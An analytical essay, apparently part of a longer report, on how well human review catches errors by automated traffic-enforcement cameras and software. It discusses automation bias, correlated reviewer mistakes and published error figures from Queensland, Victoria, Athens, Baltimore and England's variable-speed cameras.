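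ITV News does not report whether a council employee examined the picture before the notice went out. Perhaps nobody did, or someone compared only a close-up of the lettering with the software's reading and judged them close enough. Anyone who looked at the whole image would have seen that there was no vehicle in it, as the Knights did at once. Hanssen's reviewers may have looked at the right part of the picture and misjudged it. More training in how to recognise a phone might therefore help with the Dutch mistake, but it would not have prevented the one in Bath.

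### Why people accept the machine's answer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough independent checking. In *Values? Camera? Action!*, an officer the ethnographer calls William noticed during a session that the software had misread a plate because something was stuck in front of it. The driver had committed no offence, so the error had no consequences. William said he usually checked all the plates before closing the software, then realised he had not checked any others that day. He went through them and found that every one was correct. "That really makes you lazy", he said. He joked that it was good for the camera to make mistakes sometimes, because that forced officers to pay attention.

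The ethnographer found that officers looked critically at the pictures of drivers, which the software often misjudged, but neglected the plates, which it nearly always read correctly. Officers can reasonably check a reliable machine less often, but if they stop checking altogether, they will miss the rare misreading that sends a fine to the wrong person.

Psychologists have studied this in aviation and other fields for decades. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*. They concluded that automation bias affects experts and beginners, individuals and teams, and that training and instructions do not prevent it. They argue that it happens largely because people with several tasks shift their attention away from the one the machine seems to be handling well. An officer who does paperwork in the van while flagged cases accumulate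 is in much the same position.

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), an earlier experiment, shows how strong the effect can be. Volunteers monitored a simulated flight using gauges that were always correct. Some also had a computer aid that announced events and recommended actions, and was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, the volunteers using it missed the event about 40% of the time, compared with about 3% for those without an aid. When the aid recommended something the gauges contradicted, the volunteers using it followed the recommendation about two-thirds of the time. They could see the correct information on the gauges, just as Hanssen's reviewers could see the empty hand.

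The parallel is not exact, because the volunteers were students doing several tasks at once, while a traffic reviewer's main task is to look at the evidence. Reviewers also have little reason to trust a flag that usually turns out to be false. Automation bias should therefore be weaker when they judge phone images at the first stage, and stronger when they check plates and speed readings, where they seldom find the machine wrong. This is an inference, although William's behaviour fits it.

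### Rare offences and rare mistakes

Reviewers' errors also depend on how common real offences are among the cases they see, which is known as the prevalence effect. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools among pictures of other objects, a task similar to checking luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. People who rarely find a target become quicker to decide that there isn't one.

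Reviewers can also make the opposite error when targets are common. In *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, Wolfe and Van Wert (2010) raised the share of images with a target to 98% in a simulated baggage search, and volunteers reported more targets that did not exist. Results for face comparisons are less consistent. In *Infrequent identity mismatches are frequently undetected*, Papesh and Goldinger (2014) found that people more often failed to notice that two photographs showed different people when such pairs were rare. Bindemann and colleagues had found no such effect in 2010.

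If the prevalence effect applies to traffic cameras, successive reviewers are prone to different errors. The first reviewer of phone images in Victoria sees mostly innocent drivers and may come to expect an innocent explanation, so the more likely error is rejecting a real offence and letting the offender go. The contractor removes most of the false flags before the images reach the police. A confirming officer who has seen 50 phones in a row may then mistake a wallet in the next picture for a phone, which leads to a wrongful fine. These predictions come from laboratory work on other tasks, and only an experiment with traffic reviewers could show how large the effects are.

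Reviewers may also make the same errors as each other, and this overlap affects the value of a second check more than the number of errors does. Suppose the software sends 1,000 flagged images to a first reviewer, and 200 of them show a real offence. The reviewer accepts 90% of the real offences and 5% of the 800 false flags, so a second reviewer receives 180 real offences and 40 false flags. False flags now make up 18% of the images, down from 80%.

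If the second reviewer makes errors at the same rates as the first, and independently, 162 real offences and two false flags remain, so about one fine in 80 is wrongful. But the 40 false flags that reach the second reviewer are the ones that fooled the first, and the same wallet or raised hand may well fool both. If the second reviewer accepts half of them, 20 remain and about one fine in nine is wrongful. An agency that assumes its reviewers are independent would expect only two false flags to get through.

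### Harder mistakes behind a stricter threshold

Face recognition software gives two photographs a similarity score and declares a match if the score exceeds a threshold. A stricter threshold removes the easy false matches, and the ones that remain are pairs of people who look very much alike. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment to measure how well people catch these remaining mistakes.

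They ran four commercial programs on passport-style photographs of about 2,000 people and collected pairs of different people that each program would have matched. They sorted these pairs into three bands by the strictness of the threshold they passed. Pairs in the lowest band passed a threshold at which the program wrongly matches between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 pairs of different people. Pairs in the highest band passed one at which it wrongly matches between one in 100,000 and one in a million. They took the three highest-scoring pairs from each band and added three genuine matches.

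The 801 volunteers had no training in comparing faces. Each judged 12 pairs from one program on a seven-point scale, from absolutely certain the people were different to absolutely certain they were the same. They had no time limit, but most finished within ten minutes, an average of at most 50 seconds per pair. The volunteers accepted 8.5% of the false matches in the lowest band and 21% in the highest. They rejected a third of the genuine matches, with "not sure" counting as a rejection.

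The measure d′ (d-prime) shows how well people tell genuine matches from false ones, separately from their general readiness to say "same" or "different". It is calculated by converting the shares of genuine and false matches that people accept into positions on a normal curve, then subtracting the false-match position from the genuine-match position. A value of zero means guessing. For the lowest band, d′ is 0.44 − (−1.37) = 1.81, and for the highest it is 0.44 − (−0.80) = 1.24. The volunteers were therefore worse at telling genuine matches from false ones when the pairs were most similar, not just more willing to say "same".

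By the paper's figures, people caught about 91% of the mistakes in the lowest band and 79% in the highest, so the share they missed more than doubled. The claim in its discussion that detection rates "dropped by more than half" overstates the decline.

A stricter threshold can still leave fewer mistakes in total. In ten million comparisons of different people, the lowest band would contain about 9,000 false matches and the highest about 90. At the error rates in the experiment, reviewers would wrongly confirm 765 from the lowest band and 19 from the highest. The true numbers might be lower, since the volunteers saw only the most similar pairs in each band. However, an agency that adopts a stricter threshold cannot assume that its reviewers will catch the same proportion of errors as before.

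The choice of software also mattered, even though the four programs were about equally accurate. In the highest band, the paper's figures imply that volunteers accepted about 17% of the false matches from two of the programs and 29% of those from another. An agency that compares products only on accuracy could choose the one whose mistakes its reviewers are least likely to catch.

Phone cameras may behave in a similar way. As the threshold rises, the software stops flagging hands on the steering wheel but still flags wallets and hands held to an ear. The officer then receives fewer false flags, but those that remain are harder to recognise. According to the prevalence research, their rarity could also make the officer more inclined to accept them.

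This comparison warrants caution for several reasons. People have brain regions specialised for faces, and the volunteers compared two pictures, while a phone reviewer interprets one scene. The closest equivalent in traffic enforcement is comparing two photographs of a car from an average-speed system. The pictures in the experiment were sharp and evenly lit, unlike many taken through a windscreen. Trained reviewers would probably do better than the volunteers.

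Two features of the experiment may make people look better at this task than they would be at work. Edakoth and colleagues did not tell the volunteers what the software had decided, to avoid influencing them, whereas a traffic reviewer knows that the software has flagged every case. Nine of the 12 pairs were also false matches, so people had good reason to answer "different". At the last stage of traffic review, most cases are real offences, so reviewers expect the flag to be correct.

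### When researchers assume that review works

Developers of enforcement software often mention human review as a safeguard, and some give figures for its effect. *DashCop* (Rawat, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses dashcam video from Indian roads to detect motorcyclists without helmets and motorcycles carrying three people. The system reads the plate and prepares an electronic ticket for the traffic authorities to approve. In a test on 100 videos, 84.21% of the automatic tickets were correct, and the system found 63.16% of the offences. The paper reports 100% and 69.57% with human review, and states that review eliminates false positives.

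The paper does not describe any test of reviewers. It gives no number of reviewers, no instructions, no time per ticket and no record of decisions. The 100% figure appears to be an assumption that reviewers reject every wrong ticket and accept every correct one.

The other percentages support this reading. The automatic results fit a count of 48 correct tickets, nine wrong ones and 28 missed offences. The results with human review fit 48 correct tickets, none wrong and 21 missed offences. Missed offences fell by seven, yet a reviewer who sees only the tickets cannot find an offence that the software missed. Possibly, seven of the wrong tickets were for real offences with a misread plate, and the automatic count included each as both a wrong ticket and a missed offence. Removing those tickets from the calculation would then improve both figures even if nobody had looked at a picture.

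Even a real test would have proved little with only nine wrong tickets. A reviewer who accepts one wrong ticket in four would still reject all nine about 8% of the time. A useful test would need many more wrong tickets, mixed with correct ones in realistic proportions, and reviewers who did not know which were which.

Rawat and colleagues were much more careful about human error when they prepared their training data. They had people type in the number plates visible in each video frame, and suspected that these annotators would fill in unclear characters from memory of earlier frames. So they shuffled the frames and had people read the plates a second time without that context. A character counted only if both readings agreed. The same precaution would make sense for the officials who approve the tickets, since they too see a suggested answer before forming their own.

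### When the check works

Reviewers catch many of the software's mistakes, and nothing in the experiments suggests that they simply approve whatever it flags. The contractor's staff in Victoria reject most flags, and the untrained volunteers in the face experiment rejected about four in five of the most convincing false matches. The Dutch officers deleted photographs that were not clear enough, even when they believed the driver was guilty.

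Reviewers are most useful when they can use information that the software doesn't. A plate reader detects characters, so it read the word on the T-shirt as a plate, while a person would notice at once that a pedestrian was wearing it. Edakoth and colleagues make a similar point about faces, where people can use scars and tattoos that a program may not. With a sharp photograph and a second camera angle, reviewers should be able to reject many false phone flags just as easily. To do so, they need to see the whole image on the screen and have enough time to look at it.

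Stricter reviewers miss more real offences. If traffic reviewers rejected a third of the real offences, as the volunteers did with genuine matches, 1,000 phone users in the queue would produce about 670 fines. An authority may accept this, since letting an offender go is usually less serious than fining an innocent driver. But if it judges reviewers by the number of cases they confirm, it gives them a reason to confirm doubtful ones.

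Changing the order in which reviewers see things may be easier than telling them to be more careful, given what Parasuraman and Manzey concluded about training and instructions. In the Dutch system, the officer sees the plate and the software's reading together, and naturally glances from one to the other and agrees. If the screen hid the reading until the officer typed in the number, the officer would have to read the plate. This would take a few more seconds per case, but William could not have gone through a whole session without checking the plates.

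## How many wrong fines get past review

Governments publish how many vehicles their cameras photograph and how many fines follow. They seldom publish how many of those fines are wrong, and nobody can work it out from the published counts without further assumptions.

### Three error rates

The share of flags that are false measures how the software performs at its chosen threshold, and the share of those false flags that reviewers accept measures how often they miss its errors. The share of issued fines that are wrongful measures the result of the whole process, and is the figure that matters to a driver who receives a notice.

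These rates can differ widely within a single scheme. Suppose the software raises 1,000 flags, of which 900 are false. Reviewers accept nine of the 900 false flags and 91 of the 100 real offences, so the authority issues 100 fines. Then 90% of flags are false, reviewers accept 1% of the false flags, and 9% of the fines are wrongful. A newspaper could report any of the three as the system's error rate.

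If f is the share of flags that are false, p the share of false flags that reviewers accept and a the share of real offences that they accept, the wrongful share of fines is fp / (fp + (1 − f)a). This share depends on both the software and the reviewers. If better software cut the share of false flags from 90% to 50% and reviewers performed as before, they would accept five false flags and 455 real offences, so about 1% of fines would be wrongful. But if reviewers became less careful and accepted 5% of false flags, about 5% of fines would be wrongful, and much of the benefit of the better software would be lost.

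The confirmation rate, the share of cases that reviewers accept, is usually the only one of these figures an outsider can calculate. In the example it is 10%, the same as the share of flags that were real offences. This makes the reviewers appear to have made no mistakes, but they rejected nine real offences and accepted nine false flags, and these errors cancel out in the rate.

### Queensland in 2024

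Queensland has published unusually complete counts. According to the Queensland Audit Office, the state's phone and seatbelt software made 208.4 million assessments in 2024 and passed 2.7 million of them to the camera vendor's staff. The staff sent 137,000 potential offences to the Queensland Revenue Office, which issued 114,000 fines.

The software discarded 98.7% of what it assessed. The vendor's staff forwarded about 5% of the flags they reviewed to the revenue office, which issued fines in about 83% of the cases it received. Overall, about one flag in 24 led to a fine.

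The first count is the number of assessments. The software can assess the same photograph for both a phone offence and a seatbelt offence, so fewer than 208.4 million vehicles passed the cameras. The last count includes fines that the state later withdrew, which the audit does not report separately.

The counts show how much work each stage removes from the next, but they are compatible with very different numbers of wrongful fines, even though the Queensland Audit Office presents them as an insight into the program's accuracy. Perhaps 114,000 of the cases that reached the revenue office were real offences and its staff judged every case correctly, so no fine was wrongful. Or perhaps 112,000 were real, and the staff fined 109,000 of those drivers along with 5,000 innocent ones, while rejecting 3,000 real offences and 20,000 false flags. In that case 4.4% of fines would be wrongful, yet the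 totals would still be 114,000 fines and 23,000 rejections.

### An illustration with two final reviewers

Two people at the revenue office review every potential offence. The following calculation uses Queensland's counts to illustrate how much it might matter whether both reviewers make the same mistakes. It does not estimate Queensland's actual errors.

We can estimate the number of wrongful fines by assuming that all 23,000 final rejections were correct, that each of the two reviewers wrongly accepts 10% of false cases, and that the office issues a fine only if both accept. If their mistakes are independent, both reviewers accept a false case 10% × 10% = 1% of the time. The 23,000 rejections are then 99% of all false cases, so there were about 23,230 false cases, and about 230 of them became wrongful fines. That is about 0.2% of the 114,000 fines issued.

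If the second reviewer merely repeats the first one's decision, the pair misses 10% of false cases, so the 23,000 rejections are 90% of the false cases that arrived. About 25,560 false cases arrived and about 2,560 became wrongful fines, or 2.2% of the total. The office has the same number of staff and publishes the same counts, but it wrongly fines eleven times as many drivers.

Real reviewers probably fall somewhere in between. If the second reviewer catches half of the false cases that fooled the first, there will be about 1,210 wrongful fines, or 1.1%.

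Whether two reviewers make their mistakes independently can matter more than how accurate each one is. Two reviewers who each miss 20% of false cases, but independently, would let through about 960 wrongful fines, well under half as many as two who each miss only 10% but always agree. An agency could therefore prevent more wrongful fines by hiding the first decision from the second reviewer than by training both to be more accurate.

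The calculation also shows that the three error rates can differ widely. If the vendor's staff were also right about everything they rejected, about 96% of the software's flags were false. Between one in 11,000 and one in 1,000 of those false flags passed every stage of review, and between 0.2% and 2.2% of the fines were wrongful. A spokesperson could therefore truthfully say that human review had removed 99.9% of the false flags even if one fine in 45 was wrongful.

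The weakest assumption is that every rejection was correct. Reviewers also reject unclear pictures, and some of those show real offences. If only half of the 23,000 rejected cases were false flags, the estimates of wrongful fines would also halve. The 10% miss rate is invented, and the results are more sensitive to it than to anything else. To measure the real rate, the state would have to give its reviewers cases whose correct outcomes it already knew.

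### The same share of flags in Victoria

According to the Victorian Auditor-General's Office, Victoria's phone and seatbelt cameras photographed 31,437,979 vehicles from July 2023 to September 2025, and the police issued 188,493 fines, or six per 1,000 vehicles. The software flags 147 of every 1,000 vehicles, so about 4.1% of flags end in a fine, compared with 4.2% in Queensland.

The share of flags that end in fines is almost the same in the two programs, but Victoria's software flags far more vehicles. It flags about 15% of vehicles, while Queensland's flags 1.3% of assessments. Even if every vehicle in Queensland went through two assessments and the flags all fell on different vehicles, the software would flag fewer than 3% of them. Victoria also issues far more fines relative to the traffic it photographs. This could be because more drivers there break the rules, the software misses fewer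 offenders, or the reviewers accept weaker pictures, and the counts are not enough to tell which. The similar share of flags that end in fines therefore does not mean that the software or the reviewers are equally accurate.

Wrongful fines could become a larger share of the total as drivers behave better. Victoria's government reports that 0.69% of road users broke the phone and seatbelt rules in July to September 2023, and 0.47% in the same months of 2025. If 100 drivers per million were wrongly fined in both periods, and every offender was fined too, the total would fall from 7,000 fines per million vehicles to 4,800. The wrongful share would rise from 1.4% to 2.1%, even though neither the software nor the reviewers had become less accurate. The decline in offences is uncertain, however, because the share of people who admitted in surveys to using a phone while driving did not fall between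 2022 and 2024.

### Athens and the 400 confirmed cases

The Greek government installed eight AI cameras at busy junctions in and around Athens in December 2025. The cameras can detect phone use, missing seatbelts and helmets, speeding, red-light offences and misuse of bus and emergency lanes. Police officers check the recordings and decide whether to issue a fine.

People were confusing flags with fines before the police had sent any fines. In January 2026 Proto Thema's headline *Μόνο μία AI κάμερα στη Μεσογείων «έκοψε» 28.000 κλήσεις για κόκκινο* credited a single camera with 28,000 red-light fines in a month. The article itself explained that the cameras were not yet sending fines and that the 27,736 recordings included drivers who had stopped on the pedestrian crossing.

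Electronic fines started at the end of March. In the first month the eight cameras recorded 13,705 flags, according to official figures in Τα Νέα's *Από το φανάρι στο κινητό* (2026), which calls them violations.

In June, Carscoops' *AI Cameras Fined Empty Seats For Not Wearing Seatbelts* reported on leaked data covering about 13,000 flags from April and May. Officers had reviewed 5,500 of the flags and approved 400, or about 7%. The article's approval rate of 3% also counts the other 7,500 flags, which can't be used to measure accuracy because nobody had yet decided on them.

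Even that figure overstates the software's error rate. Officers rejected 3,800 of the reviewed cases because the cameras had calculated an average speed, a method with no basis in Greek law. Many of those drivers may well have been speeding. The other 1,300 rejections were for phones, seatbelts and similar offences, where the software had mistaken dark objects for phones or misread gestures such as vaping and changing gear. Excluding the speeding cases, officers rejected 1,300 of 1,700 flags, or 76%.

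The headline of LiFO's *«Έξυπνες κάμερες»* (2026) reported allegations that the failure rate reached 90%. Counting both groups as failures gives a similar figure, 93% (5,100 rejections out of 5,500). The same leaked counts can give a failure rate of 97%, 93% or 76%, depending on which flags are included, but none of these rates measures the share of fines that were wrong.

The number 400 is also hard to reconcile with official statements. The authorities said they had confirmed 2,453 digital fines between late March and late May, and To Vima's *Smart Cameras in Attica Record 20,000 Traffic Violations* gives nearly 2,500. Some of these fines came from separate cameras on buses, but these recorded only 328 violations in the first month, too few to explain the gap. The leaked data may cover only some of the cases or only part of the period.

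### Why Greek officers rejected flags

*Οδική Ασφάλεια* (Υπουργείο Προστασίας του Πολίτη, 2026), a July presentation by the Greek ministry in charge of the police, gives much better figures. By 22 July the AI cameras had produced 58,777 recordings. Officers had checked 34,292 of them and issued 4,418 fines, or 12.9% of those checked. For the bus cameras, which detect only vehicles driving or parked in bus lanes, the share was 67%.

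| Program | Flags checked by a person | Fines | Fines as a share of checked flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queensland, 2024 | 2.7 million | 114,000 | 4.2% |
| Victoria, July 2023 to September 2025 | about 4.6 million | 188,493 | 4.1% |
| Athens AI cameras, to 22 July 2026 | 34,292 | 4,418 | 12.9% |
| Athens bus cameras, to 22 July 2026 | 2,111 | 1,421 | 67.3% |

The ministry also gives reasons for 21,073 rejections, which few other authorities do. A third involved vehicles that touched the line at a junction but did not drive through the junction, and the ministry says the cameras need recalibrating. Another 38% involved emergency or state vehicles, or drivers following a traffic officer's directions. The ministry counts these separately, but some of its explanations appear beside the wrong reason, so the combined figure is more reliable. In 22% of cases the picture was too dark or unclear.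 Misread number plates accounted for only 107 rejections, or 0.5%.

The reasons for rejection matter because a rejected flag is not always false. A flag is false if the driver committed no offence, as when a vehicle only touched the line or an ambulance was on its way to an emergency. A dark photograph doesn't show whether there was an offence. By the ministry's figures, about 71% of the rejections with a listed reason were clearly false flags, and most of the rest were cases that officers could not prove. Officers also checked more than 9,000 other recordings that led to neither a fine nor a listed reason for rejection.

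Many of the false flags had little to do with image recognition. For example, the software may have correctly detected a car passing a red light but not that a police officer had waved it through. The ministry is considering switching the cameras off when an officer directs traffic and keeping a list of exempt emergency vehicles. Both measures would keep such false flags from reaching a reviewer.

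### Were Athens drivers fined for empty seats?

The Carscoops headline states that the cameras fined empty seats. Citing Τα Νέα, the article reports that the software flagged nonexistent front-seat passengers, triggering "automated notices". It also reports that officers were removing thousands of these phantom violations before fines reached drivers. If so, the notices may have been only entries in the officers' queue.

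Official figures do not show whether any driver was fined over an empty seat. The ministry lists 747 confirmed offences by passengers without a seatbelt, about 11% of all offences confirmed from the cameras. It has no separate category for rejected flags on empty seats, which might be among the 476 rejections for other reasons or the rejections the ministry does not explain. The reports are good evidence that the software flagged empty seats, but they do not establish that an officer confirmed such a flag and a driver was fined.

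There is better evidence for a different mistake. Interia Motoryzacja's *Kamery z AI kontrolują ruch drogowy. Mandat za... drapanie po uchu* reports that software in Athens mistook a driver scratching an ear for someone on the phone, and the driver received a €350 fine. The police cancelled it after checking the recording. The case closely resembles Tim Hanssen's in the Netherlands. If an officer had confirmed the flag, as the Greek procedure requires, that officer missed the empty hand that the police saw later, after someone had told them what to look for.

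### What objections can and cannot show

Objections may help measure wrongful fines, because drivers know what they were doing, but the results are easy to distort. By late May, drivers had objected to 420 of the 2,453 Greek fines, and the authorities had accepted 52 objections, or 12% of objections and 2% of all fines. Dnews' *«Έξυπνες» κάμερες* reported that the authorities had accepted no more than 2% of objections, and that officials attributed this to the accuracy of the recordings. The 2% figure appears to be the number of accepted objections divided by all fines, including those that nobody had contested.

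The figures were less favourable by July. The ministry's table appears to show that drivers had objected to 28% of the fines from the AI cameras and that the authorities had accepted 28% of those objections. This amounts to about 350 cancelled fines, or 8% of the 4,418 issued. Drivers objected less often to fines from the bus cameras, but the authorities accepted more than half of those objections, cancelling about 80 fines, or nearly 6% of those the bus cameras produced.

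The 8% figure does not measure how many fines were wrongful, because counting accepted objections overstates reviewers' mistakes in one way and understates them in another. Most of the objections accepted by late May concerned medical emergencies, where the driver may well have passed the red light and the police chose to excuse it. Other drivers who committed no offence may have paid without objecting, because they did not remember the journey or thought a challenge was not worth the trouble.

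Still, 8% is several times the highest figure in the Queensland illustration, and Greek officers had reviewed each of these cases. Better review of the pictures would not have prevented cancellations for emergencies that no picture could reveal, but any cancellations for empty hands or misread plates would mean that reviewers missed visible errors. The ministry could find out how many were of each kind by sorting the 350 or so cancellations by cause, as it has done for rejected flags.

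Lack of time does not seem to be the main constraint in Greece. The ministry estimates that an officer now needs five to eight minutes to process an offence and can complete up to 48 in a shift. Writing up the details alone used to take 20 to 30 minutes. Much of the current processing time goes on identifying the owner and issuing the notice, so the estimate does not show how long officers look at the picture. The police also have a reason to work faster, because officers had left more than 24,000 recordings unchecked by 22 July.

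### Recent audits checked the procedure

An auditor could avoid the problems with objections by taking a random sample of issued fines and re-examining the evidence. Two Australian auditors have recently examined phone and seatbelt cameras, but their reports focus on the controls around the decision.

Auditors from the Victorian Auditor-General's Office formed their favourable view of the review process by reading documents, interviewing staff, attending demonstrations and watching the contractor's employees check images. They do not list re-examining a sample of issued fines among their methods. Their conclusion is good evidence that the review stages exist and that staff follow them, but it provides no error rate. The state sets the contractor eight performance targets for the accuracy of the cameras, the software and the human review, but it does not verify some of the contractor's performance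 data.

Queensland's transport department audits weekly whether the software's results are consistent with human assessments, according to the Queensland Audit Office. These audits can reveal that the software has deteriorated, but not that the software and the reviewer have both mistaken a wallet for a phone, because the two still agree. To find such errors, the department would need to compare their decisions with more reliable evidence, such as a second photograph, the judgment of a panel that did not know the earlier decisions, or a staged case in which the correct answer is known.

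### Baltimore's speed cameras

Baltimore is a rare case in which someone rechecked tickets the city had already issued and counted the errors. Its speed cameras used radar, and a police officer had to approve every ticket before it went out. The city issued roughly 700,000 of these tickets in fiscal year 2012, at $40 each, which means officers approved an average of about 1,900 a day, including weekends.

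There had already been signs that an officer's signature was unreliable. In 2011 the police acknowledged that about 2,000 red-light tickets had gone out with the signature of an officer who had died the previous year, and blamed a computer error. A colleague may have looked at the pictures, but the signature did not identify the person responsible for the decision.

In late 2012 The Baltimore Sun began publishing speeding tickets contradicted by their own evidence. One was for driving 38 mph in a 25 mph zone, but the pictures showed the car stopped at a red light with its brake lights on. The evidence file contained everything an officer needed to reject the ticket. City officials had claimed an error rate of less than a quarter of 1%. That December the contractor, Xerox State & Local Solutions, admitted that about 5% of the tickets from five of its cameras were wrong.

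Another company, Brekford, took over from Xerox in January 2013, but the city shut the speed cameras down that April after further mistakes. The city had also commissioned the engineering firm URS to audit Xerox's cameras, and kept the results confidential until the Baltimore Sun disclosed them in January 2014. URS had found that more than 10% of the tickets it examined were wrong and roughly another quarter were questionable.

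If the 10% error rate applied to the whole year, about 70,000 of the 700,000 tickets were wrong. Under the city's earlier figure, fewer than 1,750 would have been wrong. The contractor admitted to an error rate about half what the auditors found across the system, and only for five cameras. Baltimore resumed using speed cameras in 2017 with a new contractor.

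## Faults that the picture does not show

A Baltimore officer who looked at the pictures could have rejected the speeding ticket for the car waiting at a red light. The evidence for other wrongful fines has no visible fault. The photograph is sharp, the software has read the plate correctly and the speed reading is accurate, but the driver broke no rule that applied at the time.

The camera records only what a driver did, not what the law required at that place and time. The system takes the rule from other sources, such as a stored speed limit, a timetable of school hours, a map of parking spaces or a register of permits. If that information is wrong, even a careful reviewer compares the driver's conduct with the wrong rule and confirms the fine.

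### How sign and camera fell out of step in England

On parts of England's motorways and major A roads, electronic signs show speed limits that change with traffic. Motori Magazine's *Autovelox Inghilterra* explains that a system called MIDAS sets these limits automatically and a separate camera system, HADECS3X, enforces them. National Highways, the government-owned company that runs these roads, began installing the upgraded cameras in 2019. For several years, the camera system sometimes checked a car's speed against a different limit from the one the driver saw on the sign.

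The transport minister Simon Lightwood told Parliament in December 2025, in the statement *Speed enforcement on the Strategic Road Network*, that some drivers had too little time to respond to a new limit before a camera recorded them. In other cases, the camera recorded a driver as speeding when the limit had already changed. The law firm Irwin Mitchell gives an example in *Camera Says Yes, Computer Says No!* (2025). A driver doing 40 mph under a limit of 40 speeds up to 50 when the signs change to 50, but the new limit has not yet reached the camera, which flags the car.

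When a limit drops from 60 to 40, drivers who are almost at the sign cannot slow down at once, so a fair system keeps enforcing 60 for a few seconds after the sign changes. When the limit rises, the same delay can penalise drivers who are obeying the new sign. Auto Express' *154 speed cameras deactivated after drivers are wrongly fined* gives the programmed delay as 17.33 seconds, while Irwin Mitchell refers to a grace period of ten seconds. In 17.33 seconds, a car at 50 mph travels about 390 metres, and about 29 vehicles would pass the camera on a carriageway carrying 6,000 an hour.

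The error may have required more than one change of limit. The government's independent review attributed the wrong flags to rapid changes that the camera system did not recognise, and Motori Magazine reports that the trouble arose when a limit changed and then changed back within the 17.33 seconds. For example, the sign might drop from 50 to 40 and return to 50 ten seconds later. A camera that registered the 40 late could still be applying it after the sign had returned to 50, and a driver doing a legal 48 would appear to be speeding. The exact sequence is uncertain, but if the fault required two changes in quick succession, that would help explain why it was so rare. The delay could also help drivers who were speeding, because the camera might still be using the old, higher limit after a drop.

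National Highways counted about 2,650 wrong activations, its term for camera flags, since 2021 among some six million on the affected cameras, or roughly one in 2,300. The police do not act on every activation, so not all of these led to wrongful fines. The count therefore does not support Auto Express' headline, *Thousands of drivers wrongly fined in major UK speed camera malfunction*. Lord Hendy, a transport minister, told the House of Lords in January 2026 that the number of drivers affected was "considerably lower" than 2,650 (Parallel Parliament, *Wednesday 21st January 2026*, 2026).

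The government has repeatedly pointed out that the fault affected fewer than 0.1% of activations. That average is a poor guide to the risk of error for a driver who passed a camera just after the sign changed. If 1% of the six million activations happened in the seconds after a rapid change, about 4.4% of those activations would have been wrong.

### What the police could see

National Highways owns the cameras but has no power to fine anyone. According to the government's guidance page *National Highways variable speed camera anomaly* (2025), all the data and evidence go directly to the local police force, which examines them and decides whether to prosecute. The guidance does not list the contents of the file, so it leaves open whether officers saw a picture of the sign, a limit printed beside the speed, or both.

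In the review, Tracy Westall writes that the police rely on the integrity of the data they receive, as reported in Primary Ignition's *Westall review finds 154 National Highways cameras...* (2026). The wrong activations continued for at least four years in 22 police force areas. If the file had plainly shown a sign reading 50 next to an alleged limit of 40, some officer would probably have noticed. Most likely, the file gave the limit as the camera system had registered it, and officers had nothing independent to compare it with.

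The second speed measurement that British rules require would not have helped either, because it would have agreed with the first, and both were right about the speed. An officer would also have seen too few wrong cases to notice a pattern. If the activations were spread evenly, each force area would have had about 5,700 a month, of which two or three were wrong.

The police response also suggests that police could not use the files to tell valid cases from faulty ones. The National Police Chiefs' Council told the affected forces to cancel all cases in progress, whether or not the fault had affected them. Lightwood reported that this meant cancelling tens of thousands of speed awareness courses, which drivers can take instead of a fine and penalty points, and discontinuing thousands of fixed penalties and prosecutions. Irwin Mitchell puts the courses alone at more than 36,000, or nearly 14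 for every known wrong activation, so most of those drivers had probably been speeding.

### Who found the fault

Accounts differ on how the problem was discovered. The transport news site trans.info reports that National Highways identified it internally in autumn 2025. Lightwood told Parliament that the company informed his department of an anomaly on the M5 motorway on 10 September 2025, "following a challenge to a speeding offence".

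Westall's review traces it back further, to 25 January 2025, when Avon and Somerset Constabulary alerted National Highways to a possible problem with an alleged offence on the M5. Dashcam footage from a member of the public showed the mismatch, and the police had wrongly sent a notice of intended prosecution, which warns a driver of a possible court case. Westall writes that without the footage the fault could have stayed undetected.

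The official documents therefore show that the public discovered the fault. Dashcam footage exposed it, the police passed on the warning, and National Highways later established that the problem was national. The trans.info account matches only the last of these steps. Lightwood mentions a challenge but no hearing, so there is no good reason to credit a court with the discovery.

National Highways kept sending the data to the police until 17 October 2025, 265 days after the first warning. At the average rate of just under two a day, the cameras would have produced about 480 more wrong activations in that time. Westall found ten missed opportunities to deal with the problem sooner. In a highly critical blog post, *Cover-up, spin and defensiveness do not breed confidence*, Ames (2026) quotes her list of failings, which includes wrong assumptions about the cause and scale of the problem and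 too little use of data. National Highways ran both the signs and the cameras, so it could compare their records, which an officer with one file could not do.

Drivers did not hear about the fault until mid-December. Lightwood defended the delay on safety grounds, saying that announcing the fault before a solution was ready might have undermined confidence in enforcement and changed how people drove.

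The review was independent of National Highways but not entirely independent of the government. Its terms of reference, *Independent review on the National Highways (NH) speeding enforcement issue* (2026), identify Westall as a non-executive director of the Department for Transport, which oversees National Highways. They also exclude any finding of liability or blame.

### Redress and the end of the cameras

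The government promised to refund wrongful fines, remove the penalty points and remedy incorrect prosecutions. Police forces would contact the drivers, starting with the most serious cases. Money does not undo all the harm, since a driver who loses a licence may also lose a job. Lord Hendy said that drivers could send National Highways evidence of their costs, such as those from losing a licence. When asked about lost interest and higher insurance premiums, Lightwood said that the company would consider each claim individually (Parallel Parliament, *Speed Limits*, 2026).

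By November 2026 the government said it had offered redress to everyone it had been able to identify and contact. Auto Express makes the stronger claim that the drivers have had their money back. Lightwood had also told National Highways to search the records back to 2019, when the upgrade began, but the review's count still covers only 2021 to 2025, so the true total may be higher.

The repair took longer than the first announcement implied. National Highways said in *Fix being rolled out after variable speed camera anomaly* (2025) that it had developed a "data check" to prevent further wrongful prosecutions. Ames reported in *Speed camera go-slow continues* (2026) that the check was still not in place ten months later. Meanwhile, the police relied on patrols, mobile cameras and average-speed systems.

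The Home Office then withdrew the cameras' type approval, as the roads minister Justin Madders announced on 17 November 2026. Joint testing with National Highways had found a possible second fault from the same upgrade. National Highways' modelling gave the conditions that could cause it a probability of no more than 0.1%, and there was no evidence that it had affected a real case. The Home Office still decided that it could not resolve the problems to its satisfaction in a reasonable time, according to Primary Ignition's *Home Office revokes type approval for HADECS3X cameras after 2,650 wrongful activations* (2026). National Highways is ending its enforcement contract with the supplier, Verra Mobility.

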